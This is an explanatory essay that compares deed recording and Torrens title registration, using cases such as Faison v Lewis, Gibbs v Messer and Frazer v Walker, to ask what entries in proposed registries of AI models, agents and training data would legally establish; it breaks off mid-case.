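# Lessons from land title systems for registries of AI models, agents and training data

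## What can an entry in a register legally establish?

A register is an official list of people, things or rights, such as plots of land, companies, cars or doctors, and a registry is the body that keeps it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement to make a person, a piece of property or a type of good known to a government agency as a condition of taking part legally in a jurisdiction. Governments and researchers have proposed similar registers for the most powerful AI models, for software agents that act on someone's behalf, and for training data. These proposals often leave open what an entry would prove.

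Land law has developed two answers to that question over centuries. Under deed recording, a public office files the documents that transfer land, and anyone who wants to know who owns a plot works it out from them. Under title registration, the registry examines each transfer, and its entry makes the new holder the owner.

An entry's legal effect is what the law treats as settled because the entry exists. This matters in practice when an entry is wrong and someone has relied on it to pay money or hand over goods. The legal effect then determines whether the loss falls on the person who relied on the entry, the person it wronged, or the registry.

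### Rights in land

A contract right holds only against the person who made the promise. If a neighbour breaks a promise to sell a car, the buyer can sue only the neighbour. Ownership of land is a property right, which binds everybody, including people who have never heard of the owner. Lesser rights in land can also bind everybody. *The Choice of Titling System in Land* (Arruñada and Garoupa, 2004) gives the example of a mortgage, where the lender keeps the same claim on the land even after the borrower sells it.

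A mortgage is security for a debt. In English law it gives the lender several rights, including a power to sell the land once the money is due, according to a table of property rights from Oxford University Press (2020). A lease is a right to hold land for a fixed term. A right of way is the most common kind of easement, which HM Land Registry's *Easement entries in the register of title* describes as a right that one landowner has over another's land. The word "owner" is a slight simplification in England and Wales. According to the official notes in the Lord Chancellor's Department's *Land Registration Act 2002* (2002), only the Crown owns land absolutely and everyone else holds an "estate" in it, and most people mean the freehold estate when they talk about ownership.

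People usually transfer these rights by deed, a formal signed document. "Title" can mean the right itself or the evidence for it, often a deed, and Arruñada and Garoupa remark that context easily shows which is meant. Someone can hold a deed without holding the right, because a seller cannot normally pass on more than the seller has. A buyer who paid the full price to someone without good title may lose the land if the legal owner claims it.

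According to Zevenbergen's *Systems of Land Registration* (2002), a careful buyer checks whether the seller really has the right on offer and whether anyone else's right stands in the way. Before England had a land register, buyers could check only by reading the old deeds, making searches and inspecting the land. In 2002 the Lord Chancellor's Department thought that perhaps a fifth of freehold titles were still unregistered. These checks are not enough if courts enforce undisclosed rights, because the buyer would then need the consent of people they have no way of discovering.

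When people have conflicting claims to the same property, the law uses some standard concepts to decide who bears the loss. Notice is knowledge of a rival claim, including knowledge that the law attributes to a person who could have looked it up. Priority determines which of two competing claims prevails, often the earlier one. A good-faith purchaser is someone who pays for property without notice of a rival claim, and the law sometimes lets that buyer keep the property even against the true owner. In British law, a person who is still paying for a car on hire purchase, and does not yet own it, can give good title to an innocent buyer who knows nothing of the agreement, as a decision published by London Tribunals explains.

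### Five legal effects

At its weakest, an entry helps officials do their work without changing anyone's private rights. Hadfield traces land registers back to official maps that showed each plot and the person who owed tax on it. If such a map has the wrong name on it, the bill goes to the wrong person, who complains, and an official corrects the map. Ownership of the land doesn't change. People do produce tax receipts in ownership disputes, and a court may give them some weight, but that is a by-product. Zevenbergen reports a wide gulf between those who think land registration exists mainly to benefit landowners and those who regard it as an instrument of state control, and a map used only for tax fits entirely within the second view.

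A register can also give notice and fix priority without proving that any right exists. Suppose a bakery borrows money and offers its ovens as security, so that the lender may take and sell them if the bakery fails to repay. The bakery keeps using the ovens, and a second lender who inspects them sees no sign of the first lender's claim. The *Registry Guide*, a model from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses this problem with a short public notice. The bakery and the lender create the security right by private agreement, which they do not submit to the registry. Filing the notice makes the right effective against third parties, and competing lenders generally rank in order of filing. American law has much the same rule. The New York State Senate's *Priorities among Conflicting Security Interests in and Agricultural Liens on Same Collateral* (2014)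 ranks competing interests by the time of filing or of "perfection", the step that makes a security interest effective against third parties.

The notice itself proves very little. A lender may file before any agreement exists, to secure its priority over later claims, and if the talks fail, the notice refers to a right that never existed. An official comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions* states that a filing indicates "merely that a person may have a security interest", and that a searcher will have to ask the parties for further details.

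A false notice therefore does limited harm. UNCITRAL's *Draft Security Rights Registry Guide* (2011) observes that it hinders the named person's dealings until someone has it cancelled, whereas an unauthorised entry in a title registry can deprive a true owner of the asset. A missing notice does more harm. A lender that neither files nor takes possession of the ovens will generally lose to a buyer, even one who knew about the loan, and will usually join the unsecured creditors if the bakery goes bankrupt. UNCITRAL considers it unrealistic to expect shoppers to search a register, so a customer who buys goods from a business that routinely sells them takes them free of the lender's right.

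An entry in a vehicle register is rebuttable evidence, meaning the law presumes it is right until someone proves otherwise. It matters which fact the law presumes. The British registration document, the V5C, names a "registered keeper". Full Fact's *Registering as a car’s keeper doesn’t automatically mean you don’t own it* explains that the keeper is the car's regular user and that the document is not proof of ownership. For parking penalties, however, the law defines the "owner" who must pay as the vehicle's keeper, and it presumes that the keeper is the registered person.

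The presumption was rebutted in the London Tribunals decision. Otto Car Limited owned a car registered under the name "Dfm C/O Otto Car Ltd 048409", which the adjudicator took to be a muddled entry for Otto Car. The company had let the car to a driver for 208 weekly payments, after which the driver would own it on paying a further £200. Otto Car called this a hiring agreement, but the adjudicator decided that it was hire purchase, that the driver had become the keeper on signing it, and that the driver was liable for the penalty. Because of the entry, Otto Car had to prove its case. People wrongly named in such an entry are harmed mainly when the evidence is missing or costs more to gather than the fine.

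An entry can also be conclusive, meaning that it settles a point even if something went wrong beforehand. The point may be a fact that the entry proves or a right that it creates. Registering a company proves a fact. Under section 15 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 (*Issue of certificate of incorporation*), the certificate is conclusive evidence that the founders met the Act's registration requirements and that the company is duly registered. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), this includes the company's status as a limited or public company, where relevant. Even if the founders made mistakes in the paperwork, a customer cannot later avoid paying a bill by arguing that the company was never properly formed. The certificate does not establish whether the company has any money or honest directors.

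In title registration, a conclusive entry can itself create the right. Under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002, headed *Conclusiveness*, the law deems the person registered as proprietor to hold the legal estate as a result of the registration, even if they would not otherwise hold it. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) give the example of a forged transfer, where the legal estate still passes to the new registered proprietor. Because a mistake in such a register can deprive someone of a property right, the English system also provides an indemnity. The Lord Chancellor's Department describes a single statement of title, guaranteed by the State, with compensation for anyone who suffers loss through an error or omission in it. The Act also allows the register to be altered, so a conclusive entry is not necessarily final.

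A licence is permission to operate. Hadfield's examples include law, medicine and securities brokerage, where a person must register to practise and the state can withdraw the registration as a penalty. The entry makes a doctor's work lawful but does not guarantee its quality, and a patient injured by a registered doctor still has to prove negligence. An error does the most harm to a qualified doctor whom the registry has left off the list, because that doctor cannot lawfully work until the registry corrects it.

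One register can have several of these effects for different facts. In the English land register, for example, an entry vests the freehold in the registered proprietor, but for easements registration also determines priority. *Practice guide 62*, the official guidance on easements, explains that an easement granted for value and properly registered ranks ahead of earlier interests that nobody had protected. The British vehicle register creates a presumption about who keeps a car but does not prove who owns it. Asking whether a register is "conclusive" is therefore not much use without specifying which fact is at issue and against whom.

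### Olive, Frank and Bea

Suppose Olive owns a house and Frank forges a transfer of it to Bea. Bea pays in good faith, with no notice of the forgery, and then mortgages the house to a bank. Olive, Bea and the bank are all innocent, and which of them bears the loss can depend on whether the house is under a deed recording or a title registration system.

### Why people want registers of AI

An AI model here means a large neural network, which is software that turns an input such as a typed question into numbers, performs many additions and multiplications on them, and turns the result into an output such as text. The weights are the numbers that determine those calculations, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It works through a large body of examples, the training data, and adjusts the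 weights by trial and error towards a goal such as predicting the next word.

An AI agent is a system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools, for instance by sending emails, entering into contracts or running code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that chooses and takes actions without a person approving each one. The definition covers agents that other agents create, including copies an agent makes of itself.

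Hadfield argues for registering AI models because governments know too little about them to regulate them. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and public science gives a fair idea of what to expect. But the companies that build the most advanced models hold most of the knowledge about them as trade secrets, and academic researchers cannot afford to reproduce the work. Hadfield calls what is missing "legibility", a term from the scholar James Scott, who applied it to states that needed to know who held which land before they could tax it.

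The argument for registering agents is that it would help claimants bring lawsuits. A lawsuit needs a defendant and an address for delivering the papers. Company registers supply both, so a claimant does not have to track down the shareholders. If an AI agent orders stock and never pays for it, the supplier may have neither. Blycha and colleagues argue that present technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Copyright holders face a similar problem with training data. In the United States, they have challenged the training of models on material scraped from the internet, but such a claim is hard to begin without knowing what a developer used.

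These are good reasons to keep a register, but they don't settle what an entry should prove. Hadfield's precedents include tax maps, company charters and the licensing of doctors, which have different legal effects. Suppose a supplier checks a register before dealing with an agent, finds a company named as answerable for it, and later learns that the company has never heard of the agent. If the entry is only an administrative record, the supplier's claim against the company fails and the supplier bears the loss. If the entry is rebuttable evidence, the company has to prove that the agent was not its own. If the entry is conclusive, the company bears the loss from someone else's agent unless the registry compensates it.

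## How does deed recording decide who owns land?

Under deed recording, if two people claim the same plot, a court decides who owns it from the filed deeds and the surrounding facts. The recording office does not decide ownership, but its entries give notice of claims and affect their priority. *Torrens and Recording* (McCormack, 1992) explains that most land titles in the United States depend on deed recording, which began in the Massachusetts Bay Colony in the 1600s and which counties now usually run under state law.

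### Filing a deed and searching the files

Land normally changes owners when the seller signs a deed and hands it to the buyer. The buyer then takes the deed to the county office. Under the New York State Senate's *Recording of conveyances*, the seller must first formally acknowledge the signature, usually before a notary, or someone must prove it in another approved way. The clerk must then record the deed for anyone who asks and pays the fee.

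The clerk who records a deed does not investigate whether the seller owned the land. In 2008 the New York *Daily News* recorded a deed that purported to transfer the Empire State Building to a company called Nelotis Properties. According to Open Casebook's *Recording Acts*, the deed had a fake notary stamp and listed Fay Wray, who starred in *King Kong*, as a witness. The clerks filed it without trying to verify any of this, but recording it did not change who owned the building. McCormack describes the government as a mere depository. Recording may raise a presumption that a deed is valid, but an opponent can usually rebut that presumption.

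A deed usually transfers land from the seller to the buyer even if the buyer never records it. The danger of leaving it unrecorded is that the seller will sell the same land again to someone who has no way of knowing about the first sale.

The next buyer has to search the deeds, which most counties index by the surnames of the people who gave and received them. To check whether Cole owns a certain house, the searcher looks up Cole in the index of recipients and finds a 1998 deed from Baker, then looks up Baker and finds a 1971 deed from Adams, and so on back to the original government grant or another accepted starting point. This sequence is the chain of title. The searcher then works forward through the index of givers, checking whether Adams mortgaged the house while owning it, whether Baker granted a neighbour a right of way, and whether Cole has already sold the house. The searcher stops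 looking under Adams after finding the deed from Adams to Baker.

The order of recording decided an Indiana case in 2000, *Hartig v. Stratman*. John Connell sold a house and on the same day granted the neighbours, the Stratmans, a permanent right to use part of the driveway. The county recorded the deed of sale at 2:24 p.m. on June 8, 1994, and the driveway agreement at 2:25. Timothy Hartig bought the house the next year from Connell's buyer and later, according to the Stratmans, blocked the driveway. The court held that the agreement did not bind Hartig. A searcher would have stopped looking under Connell's name after finding the sale and missed the later agreement, which was therefore outside the chain of title.

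A misspelling can have the same effect. An Ohio company won a judgment for $3,331.76 against Michael Bolan, which should have given it a claim on his land, but the index listed him as "Bolen". In 1988 an appeals court refused to enforce the claim against later buyers of one of Bolan's properties. The judges thought that searching under every similar-sounding name, including Bolin, Bowlin and Bowlan, would cost too much.

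An index organised by plot avoids most of this trouble because it keeps the entries for each piece of land together. McCormack reports that relatively few states had official indexes of this type, since they cost more to maintain and need more skilled staff, and that private title companies often built their own. Even a good index can omit rights that bind a buyer, including short leases, some rights of spouses, the claims of unpaid builders and the rights of someone who has occupied the land long enough to become its owner.

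### Two sales of one field

Suppose Sam sells a field to Ann on March 1. On March 10 Sam sells it again to Ben, who pays the full price and knows nothing about Ann. Ann records her deed on March 15 and Ben records his on March 20.

Under the old common law, Ann wins, because Sam had nothing left to sell on March 10. American states have changed this with recording statutes, which come in three types.

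Under a race statute, the first buyer to record wins, regardless of what that buyer knew. Ann recorded first, so she gets the field. North Carolina has a rule of this type. Its General Assembly's *Conveyances, contracts to convey, options, and leases of land* ranks documents by their time of registration. The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Maddox v. Arp* held in 1894 that a buyer who registered could defeat an earlier unregistered contract despite knowing about it, so long as there was no fraud.

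Under a notice statute, a later buyer wins if they paid without notice of the earlier sale. Ben had no notice on March 10, when Ann's deed was still unrecorded, so he gets the field, and Ann's recording on March 15 came too late. Texas has this rule, and training notes from UTCLE, the University of Texas's legal education programme, warn title examiners not to presume that the order of filing determines priority.

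A race-notice statute protects a later buyer only if he had no notice of the earlier sale and recorded first. Ben had no notice but did not record first, so Ann gets the field. New York has a race-notice statute.

Changing the facts slightly changes some of the results:

| What happens | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben knows nothing; Ann records March 15, Ben March 20 | Ann | Ben | Ann |
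| Ben knows nothing; Ben records March 12, Ann March 15 | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Ben knows about Ann; Ben records March 12, Ann March 15 | Ben | Ann | Ann |
| Ann records March 5, before Ben buys | Ann | Ann | Ann |

In the last row, Ben loses under a notice statute even if he never looked at the files, because a proper search would have found Ann's deed.

The same problem comes up with mortgages. Gene and Ann Burkes borrowed $90,000 from one Florida lender, Olympus, in August 2004 and $65,000 from another, Argent, that December, and mortgaged the same property both times. Argent had not known about the first loan. Olympus recorded its mortgage on January 5, 2005, and Argent recorded on January 31. The parties agreed on these dates and disputed only which type of recording statute Florida had. The trial judge read the statute as race-notice and ranked the Olympus mortgage first. In 2010 an appeals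 court decided that Florida was a notice state and always had been, and put Argent's mortgage first.

The legal scholar Carol Rose, in an essay excerpted by Open Casebook, describes how American rules drifted from race towards notice. The early colonial statutes let a buyer rely on the files alone. They also let a buyer who knew about an earlier sale take the land by recording first, and by the early nineteenth century British judges would no longer accept that. Most American legislatures followed the judges. Under notice rules, however, a court has to decide what a buyer ought to have known from facts outside the files. Rose mentions a buyer who lost for not asking who had been shovelling manure onto the land.

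### Forged and unconnected deeds

These rules rank claims that come from a real owner. Sam owned the field when he sold it to Ann, and the statutes only determine whether a second buyer may treat Ann's unrecorded deed as if it did not exist. They don't help someone who buys from a forger, because the forger never owned the land.

In *Faison v Lewis* (2015), the New York Court of Appeals ruled on a dispute over a Brooklyn house that Percy Gogins and his sister had inherited in equal shares. The sister gave her half to her daughter, Tonya Lewis, who in 2001 recorded a "corrected" deed that also transferred Gogins's half. In 2009 Lewis borrowed $269,332 from Bank of America against the house. Gogins's daughter sued, alleging that his signature on the deed was forged, and because the case had not yet gone to trial, the court had to assume that it was. The court held that a forged deed is void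 from the beginning, that recording it does not make it valid, and that a mortgage based on it is also void. The bank's good faith made no difference, because nobody can be a good-faith purchaser from a person who never had title.

The result would have been different if Lewis had tricked Gogins into signing a genuine deed. The court called such a deed "voidable", meaning it transfers the land until a court sets it aside. In the meantime, an innocent buyer or lender can acquire good rights. The court reasoned that a deceived owner, unlike a forgery victim, did at least agree to sign.

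So in New York, and in most American states, Olive keeps her house. Frank's forged transfer gave Bea nothing, so she had nothing to mortgage to the bank. Arruñada's *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* points out that the victim of a fraudulent sale gets only a contractual claim against the seller. Bea's claim is worth very little if Frank has spent the money, and she still owes the bank what she borrowed. Bea and the bank can turn to their insurers if they have title insurance.

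A genuine deed can also fail to protect its holder because no one searching the records would find it. Lawyers call this a "wild" deed. Powell (1970), in *Marketable Record Title Act*, explains that a wild deed does not give later buyers notice because the index does not list it under any name in their chain of title.

A 1912 Minnesota case, *Board of Education v. Hughes*, shows how one comes about. In 1906 Carrie Hoerger sold a vacant lot in Minneapolis to L. A. Hughes for $25, with a deed that left the buyer's name blank. In 1909 she sold it again, also for $25, to the dealers Duryea & Wilson, who sold it to the city's board of education. The board recorded its deed in January 1910. Hughes filled in his name and recorded his deed on December 16, 1910, and Duryea & Wilson recorded their deed from Hoerger five days later.

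The board lost even though it had recorded its deed almost eleven months before Hughes recorded his. Anyone searching under Hoerger in early December would have found no sale and had no reason to look under Duryea & Wilson. The court treated Hughes as the later buyer because his deed took effect only when he wrote his name in it. The board could have protected itself by making sure its sellers' deed was on record before it paid them.

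### How far back must a search go?

Old claims pile up in a recording office because recording a new deed does not remove them. Rose compares the files to an overused common pasture, and thinks so many old claims can accumulate that checking them all hardly seems worth the time.

Limitation periods eliminate some old claims to land. A person who occupies land openly and without permission can become its owner after a number of years set by state law, and a searcher can then usually disregard a rival who did nothing during that time. Claims that a deed was forged are harder to eliminate. Bank of America argued that Gogins's daughter had sued too late, since New York allows six years for fraud claims, or two years from discovery. The New York Court of Appeals held that no time limit applies to a challenge to a forged deed, because such a deed is void and time cannot make it valid. Chief Judge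 Lippman dissented and would have applied the limit. The daughter had said she learned of the deed around 2003, seven years before she sued.

About a third of the states have gone further with marketable title statutes, which cancel most claims older than a certain age. Florida passed one in 1963. According to the Florida Senate's *Marketable record title; suspension of applicability* (2024), a person whose title has been on record for at least 30 years holds the land free of other claims, apart from a list of exceptions. The period is counted from the "root of title", the most recent transfer that has been on record for at least 30 years. If the files contain deeds from 1950, 1988 and 2010, the root in 2026 is the 1988 deed, and a forgotten claim from 1960 generally disappears. Under a provision published by the Florida Senate, the claim's holder could have preserved it by filing a notice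 within 30 years of the root, in this case by 2018.

Searchers still have to look beyond the last 30 years of files. Training slides from The Fund's *Mastering Florida's Marketable Record Title Act* call a 30-year search limit a misconception. Some exceptions depend on documents older than the root of title, and possession, taxes and easements in use may not be on record at all.

Florida's statute also weakens the rule that recording cannot make a forged deed valid. In *Marshall v. Hollywood, Inc* (1970), the Supreme Court of Florida upheld a decision that a chain of title can become marketable even if it grew out of a forged or wild deed, provided that it meets the statute's strict requirements. Suppose Bea, in Florida, sells Olive's house to someone else by a genuine deed, and that deed stays on record for 30 years. Olive may then lose her claim if she has filed nothing, although an exception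 protects her while she still lives there. Florida in effect accepts that a few true owners will lose their land so that everyone else need not worry about very old deeds.

### Title insurance

Because a careful search can still miss a forgery, American buyers and lenders commonly buy title insurance. Unlike fire insurance, which covers future events, it mainly covers problems that already exist but that nobody has noticed.

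The company searches before it agrees to insure. If it finds an old mortgage, it usually requires the seller to pay it off before the sale, and it excludes from the policy whatever the parties leave unresolved. Arruñada regards this as the private equivalent of what a title registry does, since someone gathers consent from the people whose rights conflict with the buyer's. Here, though, they do it because a buyer wants it, and no law requires it.

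The buyer pays a single premium for title insurance at the time of purchase, and the cover generally lasts as long as the buyer owns the land. Policies typically exclude defects that the buyer caused or knew about but didn't disclose, planning rules, and most things that happen after the policy date. Many also exclude the rights of people living on the land and boundary problems that a survey would have revealed. The insurer normally pays the cost of defending the title in court and covers the loss itself up to a limit, usually the purchase price for an owner and the outstanding loan for a lender.

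Suppose Bea paid $400,000 for Olive's house, $300,000 of it borrowed from the bank, and the house is worth $550,000 when Olive proves the forgery. An ordinary owner's policy pays Bea at most $400,000. If she still owes the full loan, she can repay the bank and recover the $100,000 she put in, but she loses the house and its $150,000 gain in value. Often only the bank has a policy, because lenders insist on one for themselves. In that case, the insurer covers the bank's loss and pays Bea nothing.

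None of this affects Olive, because a title policy is a contract between an insurer and its customer. The insurer's opinion that Frank had good title would not have bound her, a neighbour or a court. The next buyer of the house needs a new search and policy. Many owners never buy a policy. In Arruñada and Garoupa's economic model, owners under deed recording insure only the most valuable plots, while title registration gives the same assurance to every plot on the register.

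### MERS

From the 1990s, American mortgage lenders moved much of the information about who held a mortgage from county files to a private database, because they had begun to sell their loans in bulk. The loans usually went into pools that paid the borrowers' repayments to investors, and one loan might be sold several times before reaching a pool. For each sale, the seller would ordinarily have prepared a document assigning the mortgage, and the buyer would have paid to record it in the house's county, one of some 3,000 in the country.

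The industry's answer was Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS. According to its chief executive's Senate testimony, *Testimony of Mr. R.K. Arnold* (2010), MERS kept a database of who owned each loan and who collected the payments, and served as the lenders' "common agent" in the public land records. Members paid between $264 and $7,500 a year, plus $6.95 to register a loan. When a member made a loan, the county recorded a mortgage naming MERS as the mortgagee, the party that holds the security. Members could then sell the loan to one another without recording anything further, because MERS was still the mortgagee. According to Woolley and Herzog's *MERS*, the company came to keep records on half of the home mortgages in the United States. In the Brooklyn forgery case, the mortgage to Bank of America was in MERS's name.

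A county clerk on Long Island refused to record mortgages in this form. In *MERSCORP v. Romaine* (2006), New York's highest court ordered the clerk to accept them. Judge Kaye dissented in part. The Daily Journal's *Mortgage doublespeak* quotes her warning that if MERS succeeded, it would "render the public record useless" by hiding who really owned each mortgage.

This mattered little while borrowers were paying. After house prices began falling in 2006, millions of them stopped. Lenders then had to show courts that they were entitled to foreclose, and in some cases they had trouble proving that they owned the mortgage. The county files listed MERS, which had lent no money. The database was a private company's record of what its members had reported, and an entry in it did not transfer a loan. The law professor Christopher Peterson told Congress that MERS contradicted itself by describing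 itself in its standard mortgage as both the mortgagee and a mere nominee for the lender.

The lenders had a reasonable defence. In National Mortgage Professional's *MERS CEO R.K. Arnold Addresses Company Operations*, MERS argued that recording laws are meant to show that a lien exists, and that its mortgages were on record with all fees paid. Anyone buying a house could see that it had a mortgage to pay off. Borrowers could use a website or a free telephone line to find out who was collecting their payments. A federal court in Arizona, hearing claims from several states together, found that the system was not fraudulent. Mondaq's *The Myths And Merits Of MERS* adds that the borrower's promise to repay and the mortgage that secures it are separate documents, and that long-standing case law allows them to be in different names.

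This is a good answer for someone buying the house, who needs to know about the mortgage and can insist that the seller pay it off. But a borrower in arrears needs to know which company can agree to a settlement and whether the one threatening to foreclose has the right to, and a website that lenders update themselves doesn't settle either question.

Courts ruled both ways. In Oregon, where lenders can foreclose out of court if they follow a statute, state and federal judges disagreed for several years about whether MERS could act as the lender and whether unrecorded transfers blocked the procedure. In 2013 the state's supreme court decided that MERS was not the lender under the statute, but that the statute did not require lenders to record mortgage transfers that happened automatically when they sold the loan. Lenders had saved money each time they sold a loan, but part of the cost arose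 years later in foreclosure cases, and borrowers, courts and the investors who had bought the loans shared it.

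## How does title registration decide who owns land?

Under title registration, an entry in the registry, not a signed deed, makes a buyer the owner. Robert Torrens introduced the best-known version, the Torrens system, in South Australia in 1858, and it spread to the rest of Australia, New Zealand and parts of Canada.

### South Australia in 1858

Torrens was an Irish-born customs officer who sailed to Adelaide in 1840. He later ran the colony's deeds office and won a seat in its first House of Assembly by campaigning for land law reform. *Delenda Est Carthago!* (Croucher, 2008) cites a historian's estimate that the documents for three-quarters of the colony's land titles had probably gone missing. Land was being sold before it had been surveyed, and a developer sold plots in what is now Mount Gambier from a map that marked south as north.

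Torrens's main objection was that each title depended on every earlier transfer. He described buyers who had acquired South Australian land through an insolvency court in India and built houses, a chapel and a bishop's palace on it. Someone then questioned the title they got from the Indian court, and the Supreme Court of South Australia awarded the land and buildings to the insolvent man's heir. The land was worth about £1,600, but the buildings were worth at least £12,000 to the innocent people who lost them.

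Even a good title was expensive to check. Lord Cairns told the House of Commons in 1859 that a buyer might spend two or three years investigating a title, and that a mortgage lender might insist on repeating the whole investigation a year later. Torrens compared such land to a gold nugget that each new buyer had to weigh and test, chopping off a piece every time. A registered title would be like a gold sovereign, which people accepted because of its stamp.

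The Real Property Act took effect on 2 July 1858. It made every certificate of title and every entry in the register "conclusive", except in cases of fraud or error. It also set up an assurance fund to compensate people for losses caused by mistakes. Torrens left parliament to run the new registry.

### First registration and later transfers

Land that the South Australian government sold after 1 July 1858 went straight onto the register. Owners of land that had passed into private hands earlier could apply to the Lands Titles Office to register it, and the office examined their deeds much as a careful buyer would have done. It rejected many applications but accepted some titles with technical flaws, and registration stopped those flaws from causing trouble again. Registries commonly advertise such applications so that anyone with a rival claim can object before the first entry. Many registries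 now require first registration when an owner sells.

The examination must be thorough because later buyers will rely on it, and it can be expensive. Almost all the American Torrens statutes require a court proceeding for each first registration, and McCormack cites the cost as one reason the system failed in most of the United States.

The registry also has to decide where the plot ends. Pamela O'Connor, in the land registration review of IPRA-CINDER (2017), distinguishes fixed boundaries, which follow a surveyor's plan, from general boundaries, which follow hedges, fences and roads on a map and leave the exact line undefined. England uses general boundaries. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* gives the example of a title plan that shows a curved boundary along a road when the real boundary is straight. The registry can straighten the line without compensating the owner for the D-shaped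 strip removed from the plan, because the line was only approximate.

A more serious mistake at this stage could put one person's land in another's name. South Australia's 1886 Act partly addressed this by giving a first certificate no effect against a rightful owner who was occupying the land at the time and stayed there.

Later transfers are much simpler. Suppose Cole, the registered owner of a house, sells it to Dee. Dee looks up the house and finds Cole's name, along with any registered mortgages and rights of way, and does not have to ask how Cole acquired it. Cole signs a transfer form and Dee sends it to the registry. An official checks that the form is in order and that it names the registered owner as seller, then replaces Cole's name with Dee's. Until then, Dee has a claim against Cole but does not own the house.

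If Cole sells the house again to Eve, and Eve registers before Dee, Eve will generally win. She may win even if she knew about Dee, because Torrens statutes typically provide that knowing about an unregistered interest is not in itself fraud. An American race statute produces much the same result.

The official can compare the form with the register but usually cannot tell whether Cole signed it. In 1906 an English judge, quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), described the investigation before a first registration as judicial and the entry of a later transfer as "a mere ministerial act". So a forged transfer can get onto the register, and the law needs a rule for what happens then.

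### Mirror, curtain and indemnity

Lawyers traditionally explain the Torrens system through three principles, which McCormack calls mirror, curtain and indemnity. Under the mirror principle, the register reflects all the rights in a plot, though in practice it never quite does. Lang, in *Computerised Land Title and Land Information*, points out that a dead owner's name stays on the register for a considerable time, until the title passes to an executor or heir, and that registries do not guarantee boundary measurements.

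Overriding interests, which are rights that bind a buyer although they are not on the register, leave a bigger gap. Short leases are a common example, since registering every flat rental would be a lot of work for little benefit. When Lang was writing in the 1980s, an unregistered lease could bind a buyer if it was for up to one year in South Australia or five in Western Australia, and for any length in Victoria if the tenant was in possession. Unpaid local taxes could bind a buyer too. Lang was more worried about rights created by other statutes, because parliaments kept adding to them and a search of the register would not find them.

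In England, the rights of a person who actually occupies the land can also be overriding interests. This does not apply if the occupier failed to mention the rights when asked, or if a careful inspection would not have revealed the occupation and the buyer did not know about the rights. A sensible buyer therefore visits the house and asks who lives there.

The curtain principle means that buyers need not investigate the history of a title. It also applies to trusts. If Cole holds a house on trust for his niece, he is the legal owner but must use it for her benefit. Australian registers do not record the trust, and a buyer can normally ignore it. The niece can protect herself by lodging a caveat, a notice that blocks dealings with the house unless she agrees.

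Registration does not protect people who got onto the register through their own fraud. In New South Wales, according to Swaab's *Claims made by a person deprived of land title by fraud*, the victim can sue the fraudster and anyone who obtained the land from the fraudster without buying it in good faith. Australian courts disagree about whether registration protects innocent people who receive land as a gift. In *King v Smail* (1958), a Victorian judge held that a wife who had paid nothing for her husband's half of their land took it subject to his creditors' claim. Croucher recounts that later courts elsewhere in Australia have protected recipients of gifts.

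Registered owners are also bound by their own promises. If Dee signs a contract to sell the house to Eve, Eve can enforce it even though she is not on the register. Lawyers call this a personal claim because it arises from something Dee did, not from any defect in how she acquired the house.

Under the indemnity principle, the state compensates people who suffer loss through a mistake in the register. In England, they do not have to show that the registry was at fault. But the registry pays nothing if the claimant's fraud contributed to the loss or the claimant's carelessness was its only cause, and it pays less if carelessness was part of the cause. A mistake in a deed that the register reproduces accurately does not count as a mistake in the register.

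Indemnity does not normally cover overriding interests either. A company called Chowood was the registered owner of land that included strips of woodland a man named Lyall had already acquired through long occupation. The court removed the strips from Chowood's title, and in 1933 a judge refused the company compensation. He reasoned that its title had always been subject to Lyall's rights, so correcting the register had cost it nothing, and that its mistake had been to pay the seller for land the seller could not sell.

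### When does a buyer become safe?

Indefeasibility protects a registered owner against claims based on defects in earlier transfers. Courts broadly agree that it covers someone who buys in good faith from an innocent registered owner. They have disagreed about whether it covers someone who deals directly with a forger. Bea, for example, bought Olive's house on a transfer that Frank had forged. Immediate indefeasibility protects Bea as soon as she registers. Under deferred indefeasibility, Olive can take the house back from Bea, and only the next good-faith buyer is safe.

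The deferred rule comes from *Gibbs v Messer*, which the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for the colonies, decided in 1891. Mrs Messer went overseas and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer to "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist, and registered it. Then, posing as Cameron's agent, he borrowed money from the McIntyres on a forged mortgage and disappeared.

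The Victorian courts upheld the mortgage, but the Privy Council reversed them and gave Mrs Messer her land back free of it. It held that the McIntyres had dealt with a forger using a registered owner's name, not with a registered owner. If Cameron had been a real person and had signed the mortgage himself, innocent lenders could have relied on it, even though Mrs Messer could still have recovered the land from him.

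The Privy Council adopted the immediate rule in *Frazer v Walker*, a 1967 appeal from New Zealand. Mr and Mrs Frazer owned a farm near Auckland. Mrs Frazer borrowed £3,000 from a couple called the Radomskis and forged her husband's signature on the mortgage. When she did not repay, the Radomskis sold the farm to Walker, who registered and sued for possession. Walker would have won under either rule, since he had bought in good faith from registered lenders. But the Privy Council also held that the Radomskis themselves had been safe from the moment they registered, because it was "registration and not its antecedents which vests and divests title". Mr Frazer lost the farm and had to pay his opponents' legal costs.

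The Privy Council confined *Gibbs v Messer* to forgeries involving fictitious people, but did not overrule it. Teh (1974), in *Breskvar v. Wall*, calls this distinction irrational, and it is hard to see why the McIntyres' position should depend on whether Cresswell made up a name or used a real person's.

Australia's High Court followed *Frazer v Walker* in 1971, in a dispute over the Breskvars' land near Brisbane. The Breskvars had borrowed money from Petrie and, as security, given him a signed transfer of the land with the buyer's name left blank. A Queensland statute made such a document void. Petrie filled in the name of his grandson, Wall, registered the transfer, and then sold the land on Wall's behalf to a company, Alban, which knew nothing of this. The Breskvars found out and lodged a caveat before Alban could register.

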